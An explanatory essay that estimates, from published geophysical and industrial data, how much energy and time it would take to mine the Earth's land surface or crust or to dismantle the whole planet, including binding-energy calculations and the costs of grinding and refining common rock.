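# How much energy and time it would take to mine or dismantle the Earth

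## What has to be estimated, and what the Earth is made of

Dismantling the Earth can mean mining part of it on an enormous scale or lifting all of it into space piece by piece. Physicists have written about taking planets apart since the 1960s. More recently, some writers on artificial intelligence have argued that a very capable automated industry would strip the Earth for raw material, perhaps within years or decades. Physics can put limits on how fast the work could go, because the amount of rock, the energy needed per kilogram and the rate at which heat escapes to space are all reasonably well known. It cannot settle whether anyone or anything would want to do this. It also bears on whether the surface would become uninhabitable long before the work was finished, which matters more to anyone living here.

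### Three projects of very different size

Dismantling the Earth would mean removing at least 200 times as much mass as strip-mining it, though people often treat the two as the same task. Any estimate of the time required must therefore first state how much material would be removed.

The smallest project considered here is to mine the top kilometre of all dry land. Land covers about 1.49 × 10¹⁴ square metres, or 29 per cent of the Earth's surface, so this layer has a volume of 1.49 × 10¹⁷ cubic metres. (10¹⁴ is a 1 followed by fourteen zeros.) *Studying the Earth with Geoneutrinos* (2013) puts the average density of continental rock at 2.7 grams per cubic centimetre, so the layer's mass is about 4 × 10²⁰ kg.

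Stripping the whole crust, the Earth's thin outer layer of rock, is about seventy times larger. Much of the careful recent work on the crust's mass comes from researchers who study geoneutrinos, the nearly massless particles that radioactive decay inside the Earth gives off, because they need to know how much rock surrounds each detector. *A reference Earth model for the heat producing elements* (Huang, Chubakov and colleagues, 2013) combines three global models and gives a mass of (2.73 ± 0.48) × 10²² kg. *Reference Models for Lithospheric Geoneutrino Signal* (Wipperfurth, Šrámek and McDonough, 2019) compares three models, whose layer masses add up to between 2.7 and 3.2 × 10²² kg. The models disagree most about the ocean floor, where the average thickness of the hard rock beneath the sediment ranges from 6.8 to 10.5 km. A round figure of 2.8 × 10²² kg is good enough, since other quantities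 in the estimate are far more uncertain.

Both of these projects are crust-scale mining, which means extracting rock over a large share of the land or sea floor, to a depth of anywhere from one kilometre to the base of the crust. Disassembly means moving all or most of the Earth's mass far enough away that it does not fall back. The Earth's mass is 5.97 × 10²⁴ kg, about 210 times that of the crust and 15,000 times that of the top kilometre of land.

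Under one square metre of land, the top kilometre of ground weighs 2,700 tonnes, and the full thickness of continental crust weighs about 100,000 tonnes. The mass of the whole planet, divided evenly over its surface, is nearly 12 million tonnes per square metre. Stripping the crust would also mean dealing with the oceans, whose 1.4 × 10²¹ kg of water outweighs the top kilometre of all land more than three times over.

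### Crust, mantle and core

Nobody has sampled the lower mantle or the core. Geophysicists infer the size and density of these layers from how earthquake waves pass through them, and geochemists work out their composition from meteorites, high-pressure experiments and rocks that have risen from depth. The masses are therefore much better known than the temperatures, for which the table below gives rounded textbook values.

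| Layer | Depth | Mass | Share of the Earth | Main elements by mass | Temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crust | Down to about 34 km under continents; about 8 km thick under oceans | 2.8 × 10²² kg | 0.5% | Oxygen, silicon, aluminium | From surface values to several hundred °C |
| Mantle | Base of the crust to 2,891 km | 4.0 × 10²⁴ kg | 67% | Oxygen 44%, magnesium 22%, silicon 21%, iron 6% | About 1,300 °C in the upper part, well over 2,000 °C at depth |
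| Outer core (liquid) | 2,891 to 5,153 km | 1.8 × 10²⁴ kg | 31% | Iron 83%, nickel 5% (whole core) | About 4,000 °C at the top |
| Inner core (solid) | 5,153 km to the centre | 9.7 × 10²² kg | 1.6% | As above | 5,000 to 6,000 °C |

*Geoneutrinos and geoscience* (2021) gives a thickness of 20 to 70 km for continental crust and 5 to 20 km for oceanic crust. The averages in the model of Huang and colleagues are 34.4 and 8.0 km. Continental crust covers only about 40 per cent of the globe, including the areas under shallow seas, but holds three-quarters of the crust's mass. In the figures that Wipperfurth and colleagues adopt, silica, a compound of silicon and oxygen, makes up 67 per cent of the upper continental crust and 53 per cent of the lower. That corresponds to about 31 and 25 per cent silicon. Aluminium makes up roughly 8 per cent of continental rock and iron about 5.

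A miner who stayed in the crust would get vast amounts of oxygen, silicon and aluminium, and a fair amount of iron. The crust is also the best place to look for nuclear fuel. Wipperfurth and colleagues estimate that the upper continental crust contains 2.7 parts per million of uranium, more than a hundred times the concentration in the mantle.

*The Elemental Abundances (with Uncertainties) of the Most Earth-like Planet* (Wang, Lineweaver and Ireland, 2017) gives the most useful inventory of the deeper layers. It averages the competing published estimates for each element and shows their disagreement as error bars. Its mantle figures describe the "primitive mantle", the rocky part of the planet before the crust separated from it. The crust took less than 1 per cent of that mass, so for the major elements the figures can also be used for today's mantle. The mantle would supply mostly magnesium,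 silicon and oxygen. Aluminium makes up 2.3 per cent of it, a smaller share than in the crust, but the mantle is so much larger that it holds about forty times as much aluminium.

Most of the Earth's iron, gold and platinum is in the core, more than 2,890 km down. Wang and colleagues estimate that the core makes up 32.5 per cent of the Earth's mass and is 82.8 per cent iron. Their figures for the core and mantle imply that the core holds about 86 per cent of the Earth's iron and over 99 per cent of its gold and platinum. The core is less dense than pure iron and nickel would be, so it must also contain lighter elements, but their amounts are disputed, and published estimates for silicon alone range from about 2 to 8 per cent.

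The location of the iron affects why someone might mine the Earth, as well as how. In the crust and mantle, almost all the metals are bound to oxygen, and separating them takes energy. The core's iron is already metallic, but reaching it requires getting through 2,900 km of hot rock. The whole interior is hot, and it leaks heat through the surface at 47 terawatts (4.7 × 10¹³ watts), according to the estimate that Wipperfurth and colleagues cite.

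### Energy, power and a few reference values

Energy is a total amount, measured in joules. Lifting one kilogram by one metre at the Earth's surface takes about 10 joules. Power is the rate at which something supplies or uses energy, measured in watts, and one watt is one joule per second. A given project requires a minimum amount of energy that no technology can reduce, but its duration depends on the power used, because time equals energy divided by power. An estimate that a job would take ten years therefore implies a particular power, even if none is stated.

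World energy supply exceeded 600 exajoules (6 × 10²⁰ joules) in 2025, according to the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026* (2026). Over the 3.16 × 10⁷ seconds in a year, this averages 1.9 × 10¹³ watts, a little less than half the rate at which heat leaks from the planet's interior.

Sunlight is a far larger supply. At the Earth's distance from the Sun, it delivers 1,361 watts to each square metre facing the Sun. The Earth presents a disc of 1.28 × 10¹⁴ square metres to the Sun, so it intercepts about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts. The same 1,361 watts cross every square metre of an imaginary sphere around the Sun at that distance, which adds up to a total solar output of 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts.

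| Reference power | Watts | Multiple of human energy use |
|---|---|---|
| Human energy use, 2025 | 1.9 × 10¹³ | 1 |
| Heat from the Earth's interior | 4.7 × 10¹³ | 2.5 |
| Sunlight reaching the Earth | 1.7 × 10¹⁷ | About 9,000 |
| The Sun's whole output | 3.8 × 10²⁶ | About 20 trillion |

The gap between the last two rows is the most important. The Earth catches roughly one part in two billion of the Sun's light, and an industry confined to the planet's surface can't use the rest. The Earth's gravitational binding energy, the least energy needed to move every part of it infinitely far from every other part, is roughly 2.5 × 10³² joules. The Sun puts out that much in about a week, while humans would take around 400 billion years to use it at the present rate.

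### Waste heat and how a surface sheds it

Waste heat is the part of the energy used in a process that ends as heat in the surroundings. In a foreword to the Energy Institute review, Phil MacDonald, who heads the energy think tank Ember, writes that two-thirds of global energy supply is "wasted as heat", counting only what is lost before the energy does anything useful. Most of the remaining third also turns into heat once it has moved a car or lit a room. The exception is energy that stays stored in the product. This matters for mining planets because a lifted rock keeps the energy that went into lifting it, and a refined metal keeps some of the energy that separated it from oxygen. The energy that goes into drilling, crushing and melting, or is lost to friction and in engines and power lines, ends as heat.

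A planet surrounded by vacuum can lose heat in only one way that counts, which is by radiating it. The Stefan–Boltzmann law gives the rate for an ideal emitter:

power radiated per square metre = σT⁴

Here T is the temperature in kelvins (degrees Celsius plus 273) and σ is a constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ watts per square metre per kelvin to the fourth power. At 300 K (27 °C, a warm day), T⁴ is 8.1 × 10⁹ and each square metre radiates about 460 watts. At that temperature, the Earth's entire surface of 5.1 × 10¹⁴ square metres would radiate 2.3 × 10¹⁷ watts.

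This total is a radiating limit, the most heat that a surface of given area and temperature can send to space each second. It is close to the 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight that already arrive. Some of that sunlight reflects straight back into space, but the atmosphere also intercepts part of what the ground radiates, so the allowance for extra heat is smaller than a simple subtraction would suggest. The heat radiated rises with the fourth power of absolute temperature, so doubling the temperature multiplies the rate by sixteen. Machines might tolerate a doubling to 600 K (327 °C), but nothing alive would.

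### How long it would take at today's rate

The world economy extracts 106 billion tonnes of material a year, up from 30 billion in 1970, according to the International Resource Panel's *Global Resources Outlook 2024* (2024), a United Nations Environment Programme report. The panel's data cover biomass such as crops and timber, as well as fossil fuels, metals and non-metallic minerals such as sand and gravel, as its *Understanding Natural Resource Use with the IRP Global Material Flows Database* explains. The Austrian Federal Ministry of Finance's *World Mining Data 2026* (2026) has a narrower count of mining production, 19.4 billion tonnes in 2024. Both totals leave out most of the waste rock that miners move to reach the ore, so the mass that machines move is larger than either figure.

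At the rate given by the larger count, 1.06 × 10¹⁴ kg a year, digging up the top kilometre of land would take about 3.8 million years and the crust 260 million. Digging up the whole Earth would take 56 billion years, roughly four times the age of the universe, without allowing for the time needed to get the material off the planet. On the narrower Austrian count, each of these times would be about five times longer.

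These numbers show the size of the task, but they are a poor guide to how long a growing industry would need. Extraction since 1970 has had a doubling time of a little under thirty years. If that growth continued indefinitely, the total extracted would pass the mass of the top kilometre of land in about five centuries and the mass of the whole Earth in under a thousand years. The International Resource Panel expects slower growth, with a rise of up to 60 per cent between 2020 and 2060. Even so, calculating how long today's machines would take does not refute a claim about rapid dismantling; that would require identifying an obstacle that growth cannot overcome.

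### The order of the estimate

The total energy required is the mass to be removed multiplied by the energy needed to break, refine and lift each kilogram. Dividing this total by the available power gives the shortest possible time. Sunlight and buried fuels limit the power available to an industry on the ground, while one in space could collect far more of the Sun's output.

Some of the power an industry uses becomes waste heat, and the surface will keep warming if that heat plus the absorbed sunlight exceeds the radiating limit. An industry with abundant power may therefore have to work more slowly than its supply would allow, let the surface get hotter, or do the work that produces the most heat away from the Earth.

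The same balance determines conditions on the surface while the work goes on. The Stefan–Boltzmann law converts the heat released per square metre into a first estimate of the temperature at which the ground settles, which can be compared with what people, crops and oceans can withstand. Digging does further damage, since a mine a kilometre deep across all dry land leaves no farmland or cities whatever the temperature. The date at which people could no longer live on the surface is therefore a separate result from the date at which the work ends, and the two may be very far apart.

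## The energy needed to lift material off the Earth

The minimum energy needed to move rock away from the Earth depends only on where the rock starts and ends up. For the whole planet, this minimum is the gravitational binding energy. A short calculation that treats the Earth as a uniform ball gives this energy to within about 10 per cent.

### Taking apart a uniform ball

Suppose the planet has mass M, radius R and uniform density ρ, and is removed in thin shells, starting with the outermost. This order keeps the calculation simple because each shell has to escape only the pull of the ball beneath it.

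Once the ball has shrunk to radius r, the mass that remains is

M(r) = (4/3)πρr³

and the next shell, of thickness dr, has mass

dm = 4πr²ρ dr

The pull of gravity weakens with the square of the distance. Adding up that pull all the way from r to infinity gives an energy of GM(r)/r for each kilogram, where G is the gravitational constant, 6.67 × 10⁻¹¹ in metric units. The shell therefore costs

dU = GM(r) dm / r = (16/3)π²Gρ²r⁴ dr

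Summing over all the shells from the centre to R turns r⁴ dr into R⁵/5, so the total is (16/15)π²Gρ²R⁵. Density is mass divided by volume, or 3M/(4πR³), and substituting that gives

U = 3GM²/5R

For a sphere of uniform density, the energy needed to pull all of its material apart against its own gravity is U = 3GM²/5R, where G is the gravitational constant, M is the mass and R is the radius. The Earth's mass of 5.97 × 10²⁴ kg and radius of 6,371 km give a U of 2.24 × 10³² joules. Scientific American's *How Much Energy Would It Take to Blow Earth to Smithereens?* uses the same formula and rounds the result to 2 × 10³² joules. The mass is squared because each kilogram has to be lifted and also adds to the gravity holding the rest down.

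### The effect of the dense core

The real Earth is much denser towards the centre, so more of its mass sits close together. The pieces therefore attract each other more strongly, and pulling them apart takes more energy.

The correction depends on the density at each depth. *Preliminary reference Earth model* (PREM), by Dziewonski and Anderson, gives the standard density profile. They fitted it to the periods of about 1,000 of the planet's natural vibrations, more than 1.7 million arrival times of earthquake waves, and the Earth's mass and moment of inertia (a measure of how far the mass lies from the axis of rotation). Adding up the energy for each shell using PREM's densities gives 2.49 × 10³² joules, 11 per cent more than for a uniform ball.

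Most of the increase comes from the step in density between the mantle and the core. *Internal Structure and Magnetic Moment of Rocky Planets* (2022) lists PREM's average densities as 11.0 grams per cubic centimetre for the core and 4.447 for the mantle. A planet with only those two layers, each of uniform density, and a core 3,480 km in radius has a binding energy of about 2.44 × 10³² joules. This accounts for nearly four-fifths of the increase, and the rest comes from density rising with depth inside each layer.

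Physicists also use the Earth's gravitational binding energy to test general relativity. They bounce laser pulses off reflectors on the Moon to check whether the Earth and the Moon fall towards the Sun at the same rate. Some rival theories of gravity predict a small difference that depends on how much of each body's mass-energy is gravitational. Williams, Turyshev and Boggs, in *Lunar Laser Ranging Tests of the Equivalence Principle*, put the Earth's binding energy at 4.64 × 10⁻¹⁰ of its total mass-energy, Mc², which comes to 2.49 × 10³² joules. Two models of the Earth's interior give values within 0.1 per cent of each other, while a uniform Earth gives a value 10 per cent smaller. *Testing the equivalence principle with lunar laser ranging residuals* (2026) still uses the same figure for the difference between the Earth and the Moon. These values are calculated from density profiles because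 nobody can measure the binding energy directly, but the profiles are good enough that the uncertainty is negligible here.

### The cost of one kilogram

Lifting one kilogram by one kilometre takes 9.8 kilojoules. The energy needed to lift rock out of a pit is nearly proportional to the pit's depth, because gravity barely changes on the way down. Uggerhøj, Mikkelsen and Faye (2016), in *The young center of the Earth*, calculated gravity at every depth from the Preliminary Reference Earth Model (PREM) and found it almost constant from the surface to the top of the core.

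Sending the same kilogram from today's surface to infinity takes GM/R, or 63 megajoules. This escape energy is more than 6,000 times the energy needed for the one-kilometre lift. It would raise the kilogram by 6,371 km, the Earth's radius, if gravity stayed at its surface strength the whole way.

Averaged over a complete disassembly, the energy needed is lower, about 42 megajoules per kilogram. Each load removed leaves less mass pulling on the next, so the next takes less energy to lift. In the two-layer planet, the requirement falls from 63 megajoules per kilogram at the start to about 37 when the mantle is gone. Removing the core then takes an average of about 22 megajoules per kilogram. The crust and mantle together make up two-thirds of the Earth's mass but take roughly four-fifths of the energy.

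The bare iron core would start with a surface gravity of 10.7 metres per second squared, slightly stronger than the Earth's surface gravity today. Its escape energy would not fall to the Moon's 2.8 megajoules per kilogram until only about 2 per cent of the core was left. Popular accounts can make these later stages sound too easy. *How to Destroy the Earth in Three Easy Steps*, by the astrophysicist Paul Sutter, compares removing the core to dismantling a small moon.

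The order of removal changes the energy needed for a particular kilogram but not the total. A miner who wanted core iron first, and had a shaft to the centre of an intact Earth, would need about 49 megajoules to raise each kilogram from the centre to the surface and another 63 to send it away. Rock removed afterwards would then need slightly less energy per kilogram, which would keep the total the same. This is also why published figures for the core's share of the energy can differ. *The energy budgets of giant impacts* (Carter, Lock and Stewart, 2019) attributes about 40 per cent of the gravitational energy of its simulated planets to their cores, compared with about 18 per cent when the two-layer planet is peeled from the outside. The figures probably differ because the paper splits the energy of each attraction evenly between the two pieces involved, while peeling assigns it all to the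 piece that leaves first.

### The three projects compared

In the top kilometre of land, the average piece of rock has to rise 500 metres to reach the surface. For the whole crust, including the rock under the sea, the average lift is much greater. *Equivalence principle violation in nonminimally coupled gravity* (2023) uses an averaged Earth with 3 km of water over 21.4 km of crust. The middle of that crust is nearly 14 km down, so lifting the rock to the surface takes an average of about 130 kilojoules per kilogram.

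The durations in the table assume perfect efficiency and no other use for the power. The duration for the Sun is based on its output of 3.83 × 10²⁶ watts, as given in *Nominal values for selected solar and planetary quantities* (2016).

| Job | Average energy per kilogram | Total energy | Time with all the sunlight that reaches the Earth | Time with the Sun's whole output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift the top kilometre of land to the surface | 5 kJ | 2 × 10²⁴ J | 4 months | 0.005 seconds |
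| Send the top kilometre of land to infinity | 63 MJ | 2.5 × 10²⁸ J | 4,600 years | 1 minute |
| Lift the whole crust to the surface | 130 kJ | 4 × 10²⁷ J | 700 years | 10 seconds |
| Send the whole crust to infinity | 63 MJ | 1.8 × 10³⁰ J | 320,000 years | 1.3 hours |
| Send the whole Earth to infinity | 42 MJ | 2.5 × 10³² J | 45 million years | 7.5 days |

Sending the entire crust into space takes 0.7 per cent of the Earth's binding energy. Mining it and leaving it on the Earth takes 400 to 500 times less energy than sending it into space, though the table counts only the lift to the old ground level and not the energy needed to pile the rock any higher. A claim that an industry will "strip the crust" is very hard to assess without knowing where the rock would go. If the oceans had to leave too, they would add about 9 × 10²⁸ joules, or 5 per cent of the energy needed to send the crust into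 space.

At today's rate of human energy use, lifting the top kilometre of land to the surface would take around 3,300 years. Lifting is unlikely to limit mining by a much larger industry if the products stay on the ground.

All the sunlight that reaches the Earth would take 45 million years to supply the energy needed to dismantle the planet. Sutter gives a lower figure of 18 million years because of rounding. Sunlight would deliver 10³² joules in that time, which is less than half the Earth's true binding energy.

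### What the binding energy leaves out

The binding energy accounts only for overcoming gravity, so a real project would need more. If launch machinery converted half of its energy into lift and lost the rest as heat, the requirement would double to 5 × 10³² joules. Breaking and refining the rock would take still more energy.

The calculation also assumes that every piece arrives at infinity with no speed left. Leaving the material moving at 5 km per second would take another 12.5 megajoules per kilogram, or 30 per cent of the average for disassembly. Some leftover speed may be useful, since rock that only just escapes the Earth still orbits the Sun on much the same path as the Earth. Carter and colleagues point out that debris thrown off in a planetary collision stays in orbit around the star and can hit the planet again. Moving the escaped rock elsewhere in the solar system takes further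 energy.

The rock and iron of the deep interior are under enormous pressure and would expand as the weight above them came off. On a rough estimate, that expansion would return perhaps a twentieth of the total energy needed for lifting.

Leaving material in orbit could save more energy. Putting a kilogram into a circular orbit 400 km up takes about 33 megajoules, little more than half the escape energy, although air resistance would eventually bring material down from that height. For a project that removed only the crust, this would nearly halve the lifting energy. The saving would be much smaller for the whole planet, because dismantling it would remove the mass that the material needs to orbit. If all the Earth's mass ended up as a cloud ten times as wide as the present planet, held together by its own gravity, the saving would be only 4 or 5 per cent.

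### Melting, vaporising and dispersing

"Destroying the Earth" can also mean melting it or boiling it. Both take less energy than dispersing it, and neither removes much material.

Scientific American's *If I Stop the World, Will I Melt with You?* cites about 3 × 10³⁰ joules for melting the mantle, just over 1 per cent of the Earth's binding energy. That is 0.75 megajoules per kilogram, which is plausible for rock that is already hot. For the crust, the article estimates that melting a granite shell 10 km thick would take 10³⁰ joules. This can't be right, because it is over 70 megajoules per kilogram, more than enough to send the granite into space.

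*Vaporising the Earth* (Higgins, Foden and colleagues, 2014), a two-page paper by physics students at the University of Leicester, estimates that vaporising the planet would take 7.58 × 10³¹ joules. The paper treats the Earth as half nickel and half silicon by mass, ignores gravity and pressure, and adds up the energy needed to heat both elements by 3,000 degrees, melt them and boil them. Repeating the calculation with standard values for the two elements gives about 12.6 megajoules per kilogram, or 7.5 × 10³¹ joules in total, so the arithmetic holds. But the assumed composition is unrealistic, because nickel makes up less than 2 per cent of the Earth and nearly all the silicon in the mantle is bound to oxygen.

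Fegley and Schaefer (2012), in *Chemistry of the Earth's Earliest Atmosphere*, use more suitable materials. They treat the mantle and crust as forsterite, a magnesium silicate, and the core as pure iron. Their results are 3.4 × 10³¹ joules for the rock and 1.7 × 10³¹ for the iron, or 5.1 × 10³¹ altogether. The figure for rock looks low because it amounts to 8.5 megajoules per kilogram, whereas standard thermochemical tables imply about 17 for turning forsterite into the main gases it gives off, which are magnesium vapour, silicon monoxide and oxygen. A likely cause is that the published heat of vaporisation is per mole of gas, and one mole of forsterite produces more than four moles of gas. With the higher value, the total is nearer 9 × 10³¹ joules.

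The students' figure is therefore plausible, despite its odd inputs. Vaporising the Earth takes between a fifth and two-fifths of the energy needed to disperse it. Fegley and Schaefer give a smaller fraction, 13 per cent, partly because they compare their total with the energy released when the Earth formed, about 4 × 10³² joules. That is well above the binding energy and close to GM²/R, the energy it would take to remove the Earth's mass if every kilogram needed today's full escape energy.

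Some published figures have much larger errors. Physics Today's *May the force be with you!* (2011) gives 10²¹ joules for vaporising a single kilogram of silicate rock and concludes that a weapon able to vaporise the Earth would need the energy of a supernova. The correct figure is roughly 10⁷ joules per kilogram. The published value is impossible because it is about 11,000 times the 9 × 10¹⁶ joules released by converting a whole kilogram of matter into energy.

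In simulations of colliding planets, little material escapes even when a large part of a planet boils. Carter and colleagues modelled impacts that produce a body of about the Earth's mass, including several proposed versions of the collision that formed the Moon. In their four main examples, the impact added between 2.3 × 10³¹ and 6.3 × 10³¹ joules of internal energy and vaporised parts of the mantle, but more than nine-tenths of the material stayed gravitationally bound. The planets swelled, and some became spinning clouds of rock vapour far wider than the Earth. According to Fegley and Schaefer, such vapour on the early Earth would have cooled and fallen back as molten rain and solid silicate snow.

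## The energy needed to break and refine ordinary rock

Lifting rock out of a mine one kilometre deep takes an average of 5 kilojoules per kilogram. Ordinary mining methods use about sixty times as much energy to loosen the rock and grind it to powder, and taking it apart chemically can use thousands of times the lifting energy. An industry that left its products on the Earth would therefore use nearly all its energy on processing. Sending the rock into space would take more energy than processing it, because the escape energy of 63 megajoules per kilogram is more than four times the least energy needed to split average rock into its elements.

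### Breaking the rock

Blasting, digging and hauling at a typical open-pit copper mine take about 0.05 megajoules (MJ) per kilogram of rock moved, according to Skinner's *Earth resources* (1979), which uses figures by the metallurgist H. H. Kellogg. Crushing and grinding the ore and separating out the copper mineral take another 0.27 MJ per kilogram. Both figures include the fuel burnt in power stations, so only about a third of the 0.27 MJ reaches the mill as electricity.

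Grinding uses so much energy because rock is made of interlocking mineral grains, often well under a millimetre across, and a plant can't sort them until it has broken them apart. Very little of the energy goes into breaking the rock. Creating new surface in a mineral takes about one joule per square metre, so reducing a kilogram of rock to grains a tenth of a millimetre wide needs only a few tens of joules in principle. Mills use thousands of times more, and the difference heats the rock, the water and the machinery.

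American mining as a whole uses more energy to move rock than to grind it. Bardi (2013), in *The mineral question*, cites a breakdown of 42 per cent for handling, 19 per cent for extraction and 39 per cent for processing, with crushing and grinding taking three-quarters of the processing energy. The balance probably differs from that at Skinner's copper mine because the national average includes coal and building stone, which need little grinding.

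Bardi reports that each extra 100 metres of depth in an open-pit copper mine adds 2.9 MJ per kilogram of copper. For ore containing 0.7 per cent copper, that is about 20 kilojoules per kilogram of ore, roughly twenty times the energy needed to lift the ore 100 metres. The difference arises because trucks are inefficient and a deeper pit has to be wider at the top, so more waste rock comes out with the ore. Even so, hauling takes much less energy than the chemical processing.

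### Melting it and splitting it chemically

Heating a kilogram of granite from surface temperature to about 1,200 °C and melting it takes roughly 1.7 MJ, based on standard values for its heat capacity and melting heat. Factories use much more energy to make glass from sand, 18 to 35 MJ per kilogram according to Low-tech Magazine (2009), though that figure covers all of production, not only the furnace. Melting alone doesn't extract any metal, because molten granite cools into glass or rock.

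Most rock consists of silicates, minerals whose crystals contain silicon, oxygen and various metals. A refiner must first extract the metals from the silicate, usually as oxides or salts, and then remove the oxygen. For the first step, Skinner uses a 1972 study of aluminium production from clay. Making pure aluminium oxide from clay containing 15.9 per cent aluminium took about 100 MJ per kilogram of aluminium, or 16 MJ per kilogram of clay.

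Removing the oxygen has a firm minimum, which standard thermochemical tables supply. It is the energy that the metal would give back as heat if it burned to oxide again. (The least work is up to a tenth lower, because heat from the surroundings can provide the rest.)

| Product | Minimum, starting from the oxide (MJ/kg) | Current practice (MJ/kg) |
|---|---|---|
| Iron | 7 | 22 (steel) |
| Aluminium | 31 | 211 |
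| Silicon | 32 | About 80 |

The figures for current steel and aluminium production come from Bardi and cover the whole chain from mine to metal. The aluminium figure probably also includes power-station fuel, since a modern smelter uses only about 50 MJ of electricity per kilogram. The silicon figure is an estimate for ordinary metallurgical grade, which takes about 12 kilowatt-hours of electricity and a little over a kilogram of carbon per kilogram of silicon. Solar cells and chips need much purer silicon, which takes more energy to make. Recycled aluminium takes 11 to 17 MJ per kilogram, according to Low-tech Magazine, so most of the energy used to make new aluminium goes into getting the metal out of its ore.

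Splitting a kilogram of average continental crust completely into its elements takes at least 13 or 14 MJ, according to the same tables, and silicon accounts for nearly two-thirds of that.

### Why ores cannot supply the job

An ore is rock in which a geological process has concentrated a useful metal, and almost all metal production depends on ore. A project that digs up everything gets mostly average rock. The abundances below are Skinner's for the continental crust, except for copper, for which Bountiful Energy (2017), a blog on energy and resources, quotes Bardi's value of about 25 parts per million in the upper crust.

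| Element | Share of the crust by mass | Average rock per tonne of element, if a plant recovered all of it |
|---|---|---|
| Oxygen | 45.2% | 2.2 tonnes |
| Silicon | 27.2% | 3.7 tonnes |
| Aluminium | 8.0% | 12.5 tonnes |
| Iron | 5.8% | 17 tonnes |
| Magnesium | 2.8% | 36 tonnes |
| Titanium | 0.9% | 110 tonnes |
| Copper | 0.0025% | 40,000 tonnes |
| Lead | 0.0010% | 100,000 tonnes |

According to Time's *The Burgeoning Earth*, the geochemist Harrison Brown estimated that 100 tons of an average igneous rock such as granite contain 8 tons of aluminium and 5 tons of iron. At that concentration, a tonne of iron would take about 20 tonnes of rock. True granite contains less iron than most igneous rock, at around 2 per cent, so it would take about 50 tonnes.

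Producing a tonne of copper from granite would take 40,000 tonnes of rock, a cube about 25 metres on each side. At the typical mine Skinner describes, it takes about 180 tonnes of ore, and miners also have to clear 450 tonnes of waste rock.

Skinner estimates that only 0.001 to 0.01 per cent of the crust's stock of any scarce metal is in ore minerals. For copper in the continents, that is between 5 and 50 billion tonnes. The top kilometre of land holds about 10 trillion tonnes of copper, so even if every ore body on the continents lay within that kilometre, ores would hold less than 1 per cent of that copper. Digging deeper would add little ore, because many deposits form where hot water circulates through rock, mostly in the top 2 to 5 km. Iron is common, but geologists put the world's iron-ore resources at a few hundred billion tonnes of iron, which is also only about 0.001 per cent of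 the iron in the top kilometre.

### The argument over common rock

Brown, Bonner and Weir (1957) argued that industry can process ore of any grade, however low, if engineers develop a suitable process and enough energy is available. The copper content of working ores had already fallen to a sixth of its 1900 level, and they expected the trend to continue until people were processing "the very rocks of which the earth's crust is made".

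Brown thought the rock itself could meet the second condition. Brown and Silver (1956), in *The possibilities of obtaining long-range supplies of uranium, thorium, and other substances*, calculated that the uranium and thorium in a ton of average granite could yield as much energy as 50 tons of coal, if breeder reactors used all of it. They thought that about a quarter was fairly easy to extract, for a net gain equal to 10 tons of coal. That is nearly 300 MJ per kilogram of granite, far more than the refining steps above require. They also expected to get other useful substances as by-products.

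Alvin Weinberg, the director of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, took up the idea in a talk to physicists in 1959. He credited Brown with the view that humanity would eventually have to live on four raw materials: the sea, average rock, the air and the sun. He and his colleague H. E. Goeller later called this future the "Age of Substitutability". An Oak Ridge lecture, *Age of substitutability* (1975), was subtitled "what do we do when the mercury runs out". Their answer was that society could replace nearly every scarce metal with common materials such as iron, aluminium, glass and cement, provided energy stayed plentiful. Ayres, in *On the Practical Limits of Substitution*, complains that economists adopted the assumption of endless substitution "basically for convenience".

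Skinner objected that metals making up less than about 0.01 per cent of the crust, such as copper, lead, tin and silver, rarely form their own minerals in common rock. Instead, their atoms replace more common atoms inside silicates. Lead replaces potassium in feldspar, for instance, and much of the copper in ordinary rock is in biotite, a dark mica. Grinding can't separate these atoms because every grain contains only a trace of them, so a processing plant has to break down the whole grain chemically. Skinner called the resulting jump in energy the mineralogical barrier.

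Nobody was producing copper this way, so Skinner estimated the energy needed from the clay process. He assumed that biotite made up a third of the rock and held all its copper, that no biotite was lost in separating it from the rock, and that breaking down a kilogram of biotite took as much energy as breaking down a kilogram of clay. On these assumptions, extracting copper from rock with a grade of 0.1 per cent takes about 5,700 MJ per kilogram of copper, ten times as much as from a sulphide ore of the same grade. Skinner considered even this estimate optimistic.

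Skinner's estimate works out to about 5.6 MJ per kilogram of rock, however little copper the rock contains, because the biotite takes the same energy to break down. At 25 parts per million, each kilogram of copper would take about 225,000 MJ. Bardi's figure for copper today is 48 MJ per kilogram, and *Energy limitations on materials availability* (Lubomirsky and Cahen, 2012) gives only 23 MJ for refined copper, excluding transport. *The mineralogical barrier in space*, an online essay, reports recent estimates that energy requirements are 100 to 1,000 times higher beyond the barrier. This fits Skinner's numbers for rock with 0.01 per cent copper, but for average crust the increase is several thousandfold.

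Some writers think the barrier matters less than this suggests. Bardi accepts that it may exist but considers it far beyond what miners can reach today. *A worst case approach to mineral availability*, published in *Resources*, cites a case study suggesting that mining common rock as a last resort might be less uneconomic than people usually assume. A draft book chapter published by IIED, a development research institute, concludes that the long-run question is open because so little is known about deposits too poor to mine now.

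Lubomirsky and Cahen dispute the assumption that enough energy can supply any material. Gallium, used in some solar cells, is a trace by-product of aluminium and zinc production, and they calculate that producing 100 times as much would take as much energy as all of industry now uses. They conclude that plentiful energy guarantees plentiful materials only in the long run.

Most of this dispute is about the energy needed to extract one scarce metal, copper. Bountiful Energy replies to Bardi that in crust-scale mining, a plant already breaking down rock for its aluminium and iron would need much less extra energy to get the copper. Bardi's figure for mining undifferentiated crust is 10 MJ per kilogram, which would be a modest amount of energy per kilogram of product if people used everything that came out, in the proportions in which it came. But each tonne of copper would come with about 3,200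 tonnes of aluminium and 2,300 tonnes of iron, so the industry would have to build almost everything from common elements, much as Goeller and Weinberg predicted.

Bardi describes a "universal mining machine" that would turn ordinary rock into whatever elements people needed. His figure of 10 MJ is also too low if the machine had to separate every element in the rock, which takes at least 13 MJ before any losses. The figure is more reasonable for a plant that extracts some metals and leaves most of the silicon bound to oxygen.

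### The top kilometre of land

A low estimate of 1 MJ per kilogram would be enough to grind all 4 × 10²⁰ kg of rock in this layer and smelt a little metal. At 10 MJ per kilogram, much more metal could be extracted. The table assumes that digging and grinding take 0.3 MJ per kilogram and that the rest goes to extracting metal, starting with iron, at today's energy requirements. This overstates the metal yield, because today's smelters start from rich ores.

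| | At 1 MJ/kg | At 10 MJ/kg |
|---|---|---|
| Total energy | 4 × 10²⁶ J | 4 × 10²⁷ J |
| Metal produced | About half the iron | All the iron and half the aluminium |
| Energy stored in the products | About 0.8 × 10²⁶ J | About 6 × 10²⁶ J |
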